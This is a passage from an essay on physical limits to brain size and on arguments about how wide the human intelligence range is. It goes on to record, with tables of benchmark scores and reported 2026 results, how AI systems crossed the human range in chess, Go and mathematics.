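- the average axon in the white matter becomes about 1.7 times as long
- the white matter grows about 13-fold

Larger primate brains are therefore less densely connected over long distances, and their signals take longer to arrive.

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they take up too much room. In axons with an insulating sheath, speed is roughly proportional to diameter. Suppose a brain becomes twice as wide, with eight times the volume and eight times as many neurons. Each axon would be twice as long and would have to be twice as thick to keep delays the same, so it would take up eight times as much space. With eight times as many axons, the wiring would need 64 times the space in a brain only eight times as large.

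Thinner axons would save space, but noise limits how thin they can be. An axon carries a signal by opening channels in its membrane, and these channels sometimes open at random. In 2005 Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated that below a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres, random openings would set off so many false signals that the axon would be useless. The thinnest axons in the brain are already close to this limit.

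Heat seems to be a weaker constraint. The brain uses 516 kcal a day, or about 25 watts, and the blood flowing through it carries that heat away while warming by only about half a degree. A brain with ten times as many neurons would produce 250 watts, so it would need ten times the blood flow and over 5,000 kcal a day, about twice what an adult now eats.

The neuroscientist Michel Hofman estimated in 2001 that a human-like brain would reach its greatest processing power at about 3,500 cm³, more than twice its present size. The figure depends on uncertain assumptions about wiring. It also gives little information about how best to arrange a brain of the present size, and a better arrangement might improve the brain considerably without growth.

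### Which limits apply only to tissue

Most of these limits come from the materials and history of brains. Electronic hardware has different ones:

| | Brain tissue | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to about 120 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Signals from one unit | up to a few hundred a second | billions a second |
| Power | about 25 watts, from food | 100 million watts or more in a large data centre |
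| Safe temperature | up to about 42 °C | often up to about 100 °C |
| Size | has to fit in a skull | can fill a building |

A signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross a human brain. Light in optical fibre travels 3,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be as large as a country and still pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does. A machine also does not have to be born, depend on its mother's milk as it grows, or evolve through a series of ancestors that each survived.

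Some limits apply to any physical mind. No signal can travel faster than light, wires take up space, and all hardware produces noise and heat. Heat is a more serious problem for computer chips than for brains, because chips pack so much activity into a small area. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If the brain uses its 25 watts to send roughly 10¹⁵ signals between neurons each second, each signal uses around ten million times that minimum. A signal may do more computation than erasing a bit, but the comparison suggests that brains are far from this limit.

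But better hardware doesn't guarantee a better mind. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. It probably wouldn't, and the table doesn't show how to organise a mind that would.

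## What human variation implies about other minds

Some arguments about AI start from the fact that the least and most able people have brains of almost the same design. Some writers conclude from this that minds could be far more intelligent than ours, some that people cover only a narrow part of the possible range of intelligence, and some that a machine at the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top. Some of these conclusions have much stronger evidence than others.

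### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known version is a diagram in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). The essay contrasts it with the scale people seem to use in everyday life, a line with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. In Yudkowsky's diagram, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, the last two almost side by side, and the line continues far to the right.

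Yudkowsky thinks the brains of Einstein and the village idiot differ only in minor adjustments, because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. A chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more. Yudkowsky adds that evolution prepared people badly for science, because our ancestors needed to hunt and to argue over who got the meat. We still need all our concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads.

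At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed because he himself had grown up with science fiction about planet-sized brains, but he admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom writes that, in a less parochial view, a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds". *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) says Bostrom thinks the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. A comment in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group page on the book, points out that one of Bostrom's arguments here is about perception. We might overlook a machine's progress while the machine still seemed stupid to us. That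 could make fast progress surprising, but it doesn't show that progress would be fast.

Scott Alexander put numbers on the diagram in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). They are invented, and Alexander warns that IQ does not work like this. The table compares the everyday scale with one that Alexander thinks fits evolution and neuroscience better, and shows how long a machine that gained two points a year would take to get from each row to the next:

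| | Everyday scale | Years from the row above | Evolutionary scale | Years from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | | 30 | |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 10 | 60 | 15 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 15 | 90 | 15 |
| Average human | 100 | 20 | 98 | 4 |
| Einstein | 200 | 50 | 100 | 1 |

Alexander reasoned that evolution took about 50 million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, about five million to get from there to people, and no time to get from the average person to Einstein, a product of random variation. But the second scale doesn't follow from these dates. If 50 million years of evolution added 30 points, five million would add three, putting people at about 63, barely above chimpanzees. Alexander put even the village idiot at 90, presumably because people can do so much more than chimpanzees. So evolutionary time is a poor measure of ability, and the fact that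 Einstein required no extra evolution doesn't show that he was only slightly more able than average.

### The argument in steps

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, gives a short version of the argument before rejecting it. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. With the unstated steps added, the argument is:

1. The least and the most able people have brains of almost the same design.
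2. Even so, the most able people can do a great deal that the least able can't.
3. The best human brain is unlikely to be close to the best possible mind.
4. So minds well above the human range are possible.
5. Minds with similar designs are close together on the scale of intelligence.
6. So the human range is a small part of the possible range.
7. It takes little effort to turn one design into another that is almost the same.
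8. So a developer who can build a mind at the bottom of the human range will soon be able to build one above the top.

Steps 2 and 5 are in tension. If small differences in design greatly affect what people can do, minds with similar designs need not be close in ability. Yudkowsky avoids a contradiction by measuring distance "in the space of brain designs". The human range is certainly narrow on that measure, but it could still be wide in ability.

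One of Grace's readers defended only the conclusion that far more intelligent minds are possible, and agreed that it implies nothing about how suddenly they would appear. Grace also expects AI to go far beyond human abilities, but doesn't see how the similarity of human brains supports this. We think Grace is right, because the conclusion depends mostly on step 3, which is about how good the best human brain is, not how similar human brains are.

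### Are people close to the limit?

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful defence of step 3 in *The Singularity* (2010). He defines superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Such a system would be impossible if people were already at the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach that limit so recently, and he sees little reason to think that physics or the principles of computation put it near us.

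An opponent could also say that we are at a local maximum, where every small change to the brain makes it worse, though better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers thinks this unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways that some small change would probably improve them, and because a designer, unlike evolution, can go straight to a very different design. Human variation also shows that the average brain can't be at a local maximum, since many people do better with almost the same design.

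The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, is less sure. He suggests that AI could run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Human intelligence may face the same wall, and it might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. For example, if a planner has ten options at every step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computation, so a million times the computing power allows only six more steps. This is a good reason not to expect intelligence to grow in proportion to hardware. But planners can also improve by ignoring bad options, and it would be a coincidence if the wall were exactly at the level of the most intelligent person so far. Elephants are also weak evidence for a wall, because they have far fewer neurons in the cortex than we do.

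Chalmers's larger argument is that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still more intelligent one, and so on. It relies on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%.

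Chalmers uses human variation to defend the proportionality thesis. The difference between Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, but it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it looks, because several other people were working on computers at about the same time, and the world without Turing would probably have had them only slightly later. The possibility of minds above the human range doesn't depend on the thesis, since even a total gain of 21% would be enough, if such percentages are meaningful.

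### Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, offers a more principled objection. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers in a similar way, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. Other minds could be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for that with computers. He thinks that anyone who believes in truths forever beyond human understanding might as well believe in the supernatural.

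If Deutsch is right, no mind could exceed us in the way we exceed a mouse, because a mouse couldn't understand physics however fast it thought. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence would then describe something impossible, or at least different from us only in degree.

Differences of degree can be very large, though. A mind that worked a million times as fast as von Neumann's would do a century of thinking in 53 minutes. Even if von Neumann could eventually have understood everything such a mind understood, some of it might have taken him longer than the 53 years he lived.

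Deutsch's comparison with computers also leaves out the quality of the program. Suppose two identical computers have to sort 60 names. One tries every possible order until it finds the right one, which could take about 10⁸² attempts. The other uses a good sorting method and needs a few hundred comparisons. Both are universal and would eventually finish. Deutsch can reply that a good method is a piece of knowledge, which anyone can learn. But someone has to discover it first, and minds may differ greatly in how quickly they make good guesses about unsolved problems.

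It is also uncertain whether every person is universal in practice. Some people fail to learn calculus after years of honest effort. Deutsch's view allows for this if they lack interest, hold ideas that get in the way or have brain damage, but it is hard to think of a test that would distinguish these explanations from a stricter limit on what they can understand.

Minds above the human range therefore remain possible even if Deutsch is right, as long as "above" includes being much faster or much better at finding ideas. The claim that the human range is narrow depends more on whether he is right. If he is, people would already cover everything above the point where universality begins in terms of what a mind could ever understand, though they might cover very little of the range in what a mind can work out in a year.

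### Chollet's objection that intelligence depends on its surroundings

In the 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, AI researcher François Chollet argued that no intelligence is general and that each kind suits a particular body and environment. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days on the sea floor, and a person who grew up without civilisation would do little that other apes don't. Chollet also argued that circumstances limit what people achieve more than their brains do, since a very high IQ has rarely brought outsized results. Millions of people have one and most live ordinary lives, while several of the most important scientists reported scores only in the 120s or 130s, including Richard Feynman, whose score was supposedly about 125.

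Feynman's score comes from a school test that may have been too easy or too verbal to measure a great physicist's ability. In the follow-up studies of precocious children, ability kept making a difference even within the top 1%. Chollet is right that ability was not enough for eminence, but that fits equally well with ability multiplying the effect of effort and opportunity as with ability no longer mattering.

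In a reply to Chollet the same year, Yudkowsky argued that people can solve a much wider range of problems than octopuses can, which is why only people have walked on the Moon. This seems a fair answer to the claim that all intelligence is specialised, since generality can come in degrees. It answers the point about civilisation less well, because the Moon landings depended on accumulated culture. However, a new kind of mind could draw on that culture too.

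*Superintelligence 8*, another page from the reading group, quotes a related objection to Bostrom by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave people spectacular power over the world. Davis answers that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. This pattern would make sense if most of the gain came from a single step, such as language.

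Both objections weaken the argument that greater intelligence would bring greater power, but they give little reason to doubt that greater intelligence is possible. A mind can be more intelligent than any person and still lack the laboratory, money or years it would need to use that intelligence.

### How far people differ on real tasks

In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the evidence against a narrow range comes from what people actually do:

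- Researchers in the laboratories that Shockley studied often differed at least tenfold in output.
- In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100.
- Some students have to work ten times as hard as others to pass the same classes.
- The fastest runners cover a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre runners take, though all of them have bodies of nearly the same design.
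- In games such as chess, machines took decades to get from the level of weak players to that of the best.

Most of these comparisons leave out people who never entered the field, so the whole population probably varies more than they show. Someone in a coma fails every task, and other people fall at every level between that and world champion. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is substantial compared with the range of ability below it.

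But the size of such differences depends on the task. The Putnam organisers write problems that most good students can't solve. If they tested multiplication tables instead, nearly everyone would score 100 and the range would seem tiny. Differences in output can also exaggerate differences in ability, because several small advantages may multiply together. AI Impacts accepts that motivation, learning and unrelated skills could account for part of the spread.

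Alexander reconsidered after reading Grace's work. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander suggested that people may be so far beyond other animals that even a small fault leaves room for enormous differences between people. The post imagined a "zoological IQ" of 10 for mice, 20 for chimpanzees, 50 for the village idiot, 100 for the average person and 200 for Einstein. A year earlier, Alexander had put Einstein two points above the average person. Nobody had measured anything on either scale in the meantime, which shows how little evidence there is for these positions.

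Alexander also tried the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mice to chimpanzees is larger than the step from chimpanzees to people as a ratio (five times against three times) but smaller as a difference (two points against five). Brain size itself is no better a guide, because it correlates weakly with people's test scores.

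A wide human range could still be easy to cross. Alexander thought that if evolution made people so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence might be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as engineers can make a hydrogen bomb larger by adding fuel. The human range could also be wide compared with the range of intelligence below it but narrow compared with the range above it. AI Impacts does not try to estimate how far intelligence can extend beyond the human range, and nobody else has found a way to do so from differences between people.

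### Whether one scale can order all minds

All these pictures rank minds on a single scale. For people, g partly justifies this, because those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. But Chalmers points out that abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a scale for any possible mind. After comparing many definitions by psychologists, they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts and receives information about the results. The definition doesn't specify which abilities an agent must use, so it could apply to a machine that thinks quite differently from us.

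Their mathematical version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate.

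An example with three environments and invented rewards shows how much depends on the weights:

| | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment described in 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Environment described in 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Environment described in 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Plain average | | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Agent A is more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's formula, but agent B is better in two of the three environments and has the higher average. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by success in many environments but rejects this justification. Giving the most weight to the simplest environments is odd if we want to know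 who would make the better scientist.

The length of a description also depends on the programming language, and no language is the obvious one to use. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice can make even the theory's ideal agent score badly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that the score is only "asymptotically computable". A computer can get closer and closer to the exact value but never finish, so a practical test has to approximate it.

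As with IQ, even if we agreed on how to rank minds, we would not know the distances between them. Suppose a chimpanzee scores 10 on some test, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Einstein is further from the average person (100 points) than the chimpanzee is (90). If we take logarithms, the scores become 1, 2 and 2.3, and Einstein is much closer to the average person than the chimpanzee is. Both scales rank the three in the same order. Chalmers recognises that the argument for an intelligence explosion can also succeed on one scale and fail on another, so he asks for a scale that fits our intuitions.

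Current AI is also hard to place on the same scale as people because its abilities are so uneven. Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, gives the example of a model that could code and write in dozens of languages, but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. No person has this mix of abilities, so Expertium thinks people and AI don't belong on one line. Commenters replied that a newer model had managed the 269 words, and that one line would work well enough if AI went from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything within a few years. Expertium still thought a single line would describe such a change badly.

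The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers needs a measure of intelligence to tell one level of AI from the next, and that such a measure is very hard to supply. In his own paper, Chalmers offers a way around this by replacing intelligence with two specific abilities. The first, such as programming, helps its owner create systems that have more of it. The second is one we care about, such as scientific reasoning, that improves when the first does. Whether two abilities are linked in this way is a factual question for each pair.

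We don't need a common scale of intelligence to say that a mind could be above the human range. A mind that did better than the best person at every task we care about would be above the range however we weighted the tasks. But the claim that the human range is narrow is about distance, so it has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit. Yudkowsky uses difference in brain design, while AI Impacts uses performance on tasks and the effort of building a machine. Each of these can give a different answer.

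### Broken machines

Grace's main objection is to step 7, that similar designs take similar effort to build. A yard might be full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could repair a slow one in an afternoon, because nearly all the design work for a fast car is already in it. This doesn't mean that someone building a car that is still slower than all of these can expect it to be very fast soon after it catches up with the slowest. Engineers needed about two centuries to get from the first car that could go faster than two miles an hour to a rocket car.

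A person of very low ability may have a brain of excellent design with something wrong in it, while a machine that performs equally badly may have a poor design. AI Impacts makes the more general point that although breaking a random piece often makes a machine worse, this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. A dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, but nobody expected AI to match living people soon just because it could already match dead ones. When one reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, Grace answered that this was the point, since two brains can look alike and differ in something essential.

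Grace adds that we would expect people to differ in ability even if better minds were extremely hard to design, because mutation keeps producing harmful variants while selection removes them. The differences are therefore weak evidence about how hard better minds are to design. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that better minds are easy to design, and the variation we see in humans would have a 90% chance of occurring if they are and an 80% chance if they aren't. Observing that variation then raises the probability that they are easy to design to only 53%.

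Genetics only partly supports this picture. Rare damaging variants look like broken parts, but some common variants may be alternatives with different advantages rather than faults. Still, Grace only has to show that faults could produce much of the variation, whether or not design is easy.

Grace doesn't discuss another implication of the rocket cars, which is that the owner of the yard can make the slow ones fast quite easily. Hsu's position is more like the owner's, because anyone who starts with human DNA already has a working design. If many variants are faults, repairing them might produce very able people without any new design work, but that would require knowing which parts are faulty, and geneticists mostly don't. Grace's argument therefore counts heavily against the idea that machines built from scratch will cross the human range easily, and much less against improving people.

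### Barnett's two explanations

Matthew Barnett thinks both sides confuse learning ability with competence. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, has played for hours a day since the age of five, so his beating a beginner mostly shows how much more he has practised. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett suggests that people with the same background and motivation would learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, or at least that most people could learn whatever the best can. A mouse could never learn chess, and no person could learn chess in 90 dimensions, though a superintelligence perhaps could.

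If this is right, much of AI Impacts' evidence measures training. The human range could be wide in competence but narrow in learning ability, in which case part of Yudkowsky's diagram would still be correct. Competence and learning ability can also differ in machines. Barnett notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, needed about a hundred million games to reach Lee's level, while Lee had played only about 50,000. AlphaGo had matched Lee's competence but learned much less from each game.

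Barnett's other explanation is the same as Grace's. Barnett thinks people who can't learn calculus despite trying hard have a broken part, which may be as minor as a tendency to get distracted. In this view, people with no broken parts would learn at very similar rates. Everyone has some broken parts, so even the ablest people differ.

Readers objected that learning rates differ a great deal and correlate with g, and that some people struggle even to read or add. Barnett later accepted that learning rates are "still highly unequal" and claimed only that they are less unequal than performance. That weaker claim is plausible for chess, where practice can improve skill for decades, but less plausible for simpler work in which nearly everyone eventually becomes competent and people differ mainly in how long they take.

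A general fault also doesn't explain why people are good at some things and bad at others. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) argues that general causes, such as less efficient neurons, should make a person worse at nearly everything. Yet some people who are brilliant in other fields are bad at mathematics. The essay finds no good explanation for this. Faults in particular parts of the brain could produce such a pattern, as could differences in interest and practice.

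Alexander had suggested another possibility, that most people can't apply much of their brain's power to unnatural tasks. If a powerful computer were locked so that it ran only the game *Minecraft*, a child could still build a calculator out of the game's blocks, but the calculator would be extremely slow. Perhaps most people play chess in this roundabout way, while a few masters can use the brain's fast visual system directly. Alexander doubted this was the whole answer, because people also differ widely at driving, which seems to suit the brain's natural abilities.

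### What Yudkowsky conceded

Critics returned to the diagram after chatbots had spent several years within the human range. In 2025 one of them wrote on X that the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but added that crossing it had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

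People then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always read the diagram as showing how much room there is above Einstein, which the slow progress of chatbots doesn't test. Yudkowsky explained that his mistake was about how long a machine would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and that the vastness of the space above Einstein had not been in question. Critics replied that in the earlier debates they had understood him to expect this step to take days, weeks or months, and that the similarity of human brains had never been good evidence that it would be so quick.

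Defenders of the diagram attribute chatbots' slow progress through the human range to the way developers train them. A model that learns to imitate human writing can reach an ordinary level quickly because ordinary writing is plentiful, but writing by people like Einstein is scarce. Another possible explanation is that chatbots make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge, so they pass through the human range more slowly than a system that learned as efficiently as a person would. Either explanation could be true, and either would mean that the time needed to cross the range depends on how the system learns. In that case, a diagram of brains can't show how long the crossing will take, and Yudkowsky's diagram supports an easy crossing only for someone who already has other reasons to expect one.

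## Artificial systems measured against the human range

Machines have passed the best people at several tasks, from draughts to parts of mathematics. Their records are evidence on whether performance above the best human is possible and whether a machine crosses the human range quickly, which comparisons between human brains couldn't settle.

### How long the crossings took

AI Impacts first estimated that chess programs took roughly 40 years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800. It gave draughts about the same time, from 1952 to 1994, and put most of the range in Go at around 25 years. Its later pages, including a summary for other tasks by AI Impacts (2020), use somewhat different start and end points:

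| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the highest human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | beginner, about 1956 | level with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | above beginner by 1987 | beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | beginner | high professional | about 20 |
| Classifying photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 |

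The early dates are rough. The start date for chess comes from an unsourced graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies partly on a rise in IBM's share price after a demonstration to infer that Arthur Samuel's program had reached beginner level. The end date for draughts is generous, because the program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew with cancer.

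Even if the estimates are off by several years, the games are evidence against the idea, which some readers took from Yudkowsky's village idiot diagram, that a machine at the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top. The first complete chess program played at about beginner level, so reaching the bottom of the range took almost no time compared with crossing it. But champions owe much of their lead over beginners to practice, as Barnett pointed out, so the human range may be wider in a game than in a task that most people do equally often. The three years for photographs cover only the time machines took to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

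### Chess ratings above the human record

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If one player is d points ahead, their expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players expect 0.50 each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

The highest human chess rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best engine was rated 3558 in July 2020, and engines have improved since. With a gap of 676 points, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about two points in 100 games against that engine, for example by drawing four and losing 96. A player rated 2206, who would be very strong in most clubs, could expect the same score against Carlsen at his peak.

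The comparison is approximate because engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines. Machines may also have contributed to Carlsen's record, since he has studied their games and called the program AlphaZero a hero.

Chess engines kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the level of the best human players. By AI Impacts' figures, they gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, while they were within the human range, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. If the best human players had been close to the limit of what is possible in chess, progress should have slowed around 2006.

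Go programs went past the best human much faster. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that a version of AlphaGo announced in October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May. That win rate implies a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months.

### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Language models crossed much of the human range in mathematics within a few years. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people were recently mocking the best models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for people under 20, a Google system solved four of the six problems in 2024, enough for a silver medal. In 2025 several models reached gold-medal level, but none got full marks, while five contestants did. In July 2026, systems from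 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, as did seven of the 666 contestants (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*).

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a much harder test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, specialists need hours to solve a typical FrontierMath problem and days to solve the hardest, which are in Tier 4. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, reports both scores.

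The test changed between the two scores. In November 2025, Epoch let models use up to ten times as much text to reason, and in June 2026 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. But even if all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, leaving them out would have raised the 2025 score to only about 8%.

The human range on FrontierMath is less clear. In 2025 Epoch AI invited about 40 strong mathematicians and students to try 23 problems from the easier tiers, in eight teams with four and a half hours each. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the teams solved 19% on average and the best team 26%, while 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. An AI model of the time solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the best team or all the teams combined. No single mathematician knows every field in the test, so a model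 could beat every individual on the whole test and still lose to a specialist on each problem.

An AI system that solves an open problem has done something no person had managed. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins in ordinary three-dimensional space, the points on its axis stay on the axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar is always true in a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. This would mean that every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved rule for moving the points) keeps some smaller closed subspace within itself, apart from the single point at zero. Claude proved that this is false by constructing an operator that keeps none.

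Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted the computer version of the proof. It also confirms that the formal statement matches the original question. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) recounts that on 5 November Claude read an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker version of the problem, and that it had a proof nine days later. Human mathematicians build on one another's papers in the same way.

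Other results involved more human help. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. This is stronger evidence of what a person and a machine can do together than of what the machine can do alone.

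AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a machine can reach results that no person has reached. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, objects that such a proof is no more mathematics than flying a helicopter to the top of Everest is mountaineering. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, which is a separate question from what a machine can prove.

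Judging these systems requires counting their failures as well as their successes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems by October 2026, out of about 4,000 that the company gave them (roughly 9%). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen in advance, allowing each model $300 of computing per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

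The model's score of 3% compares with a human score of zero, since by definition nobody has solved an open problem. The result shows that the model can sometimes go beyond what mathematicians have done, but can't yet do so on demand at that price.

### Why some crossings take decades and others a few years

The time a machine takes to cross the human range depends on how much work the crossing requires and how much work people do each year. If it requires 100 units of work, a few enthusiasts who do two units a year will need 50 years, while an industry that does 50 units a year will need two years. The human range is equally wide in both cases, so we can't infer its width from the crossing time alone.

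Investment in these tasks has varied enormously. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time in 1951. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI spent this money only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. The date of OpenAI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, therefore depended partly on commercial rivalry.

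More computing can also move a system up the range without a new model. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems whose human solutions ran to at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, while a system that used the same model more extensively solved nine for $1,888. In chess, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30% to 50% of engines' progress to faster hardware and the rest to better programs.

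How quickly AI crosses the human range also depends on how quickly results can be checked. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, and a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for a referee, but a biologist may wait months for one experiment. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026), argues that progress where checking is automatic does not carry over to work that needs real-world experiments. If LeCun is right, how quickly AI crosses the human range in mathematics is a poor guide to how quickly it would do so in medicine or engineering. Even so, a model that is better at mathematics may help scientists choose which experiments to run.

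### Uneven abilities within one model

A single date for when AI passed human ability would be misleading, because the same model can be far above most people at one task and unreliable at another. These are GPT-6 Astra's scores at its launch in September 2026. Apart from the FrontierMath score, they come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*:

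| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | exploit flaws in software | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | do realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | automate a workflow with several steps | 41.4% |

A score of 60% could be excellent on one test and poor on another, so the percentages don't measure distance from human level. But with a little training, almost anyone who could solve 40 of those 41 mathematics problems would succeed at automating a workflow at least half the time.

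How a model compares with people can depend on the set-up, even within one test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and it used fewer moves than the typical human on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% on the standard version, which wipes that reasoning after every move. The version with memory seems the fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they have just tried, though it isn't a fair comparison between models because the set-up was made for OpenAI's model.

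Abilities are uneven within mathematics too. First Proof's referees gave negative average marks to a third of the answers from the system that solved nine problems, largely because the explanations were poor. A mathematician that good at finding proofs would probably also know how to write them up.

### What machines add to the genetic evidence

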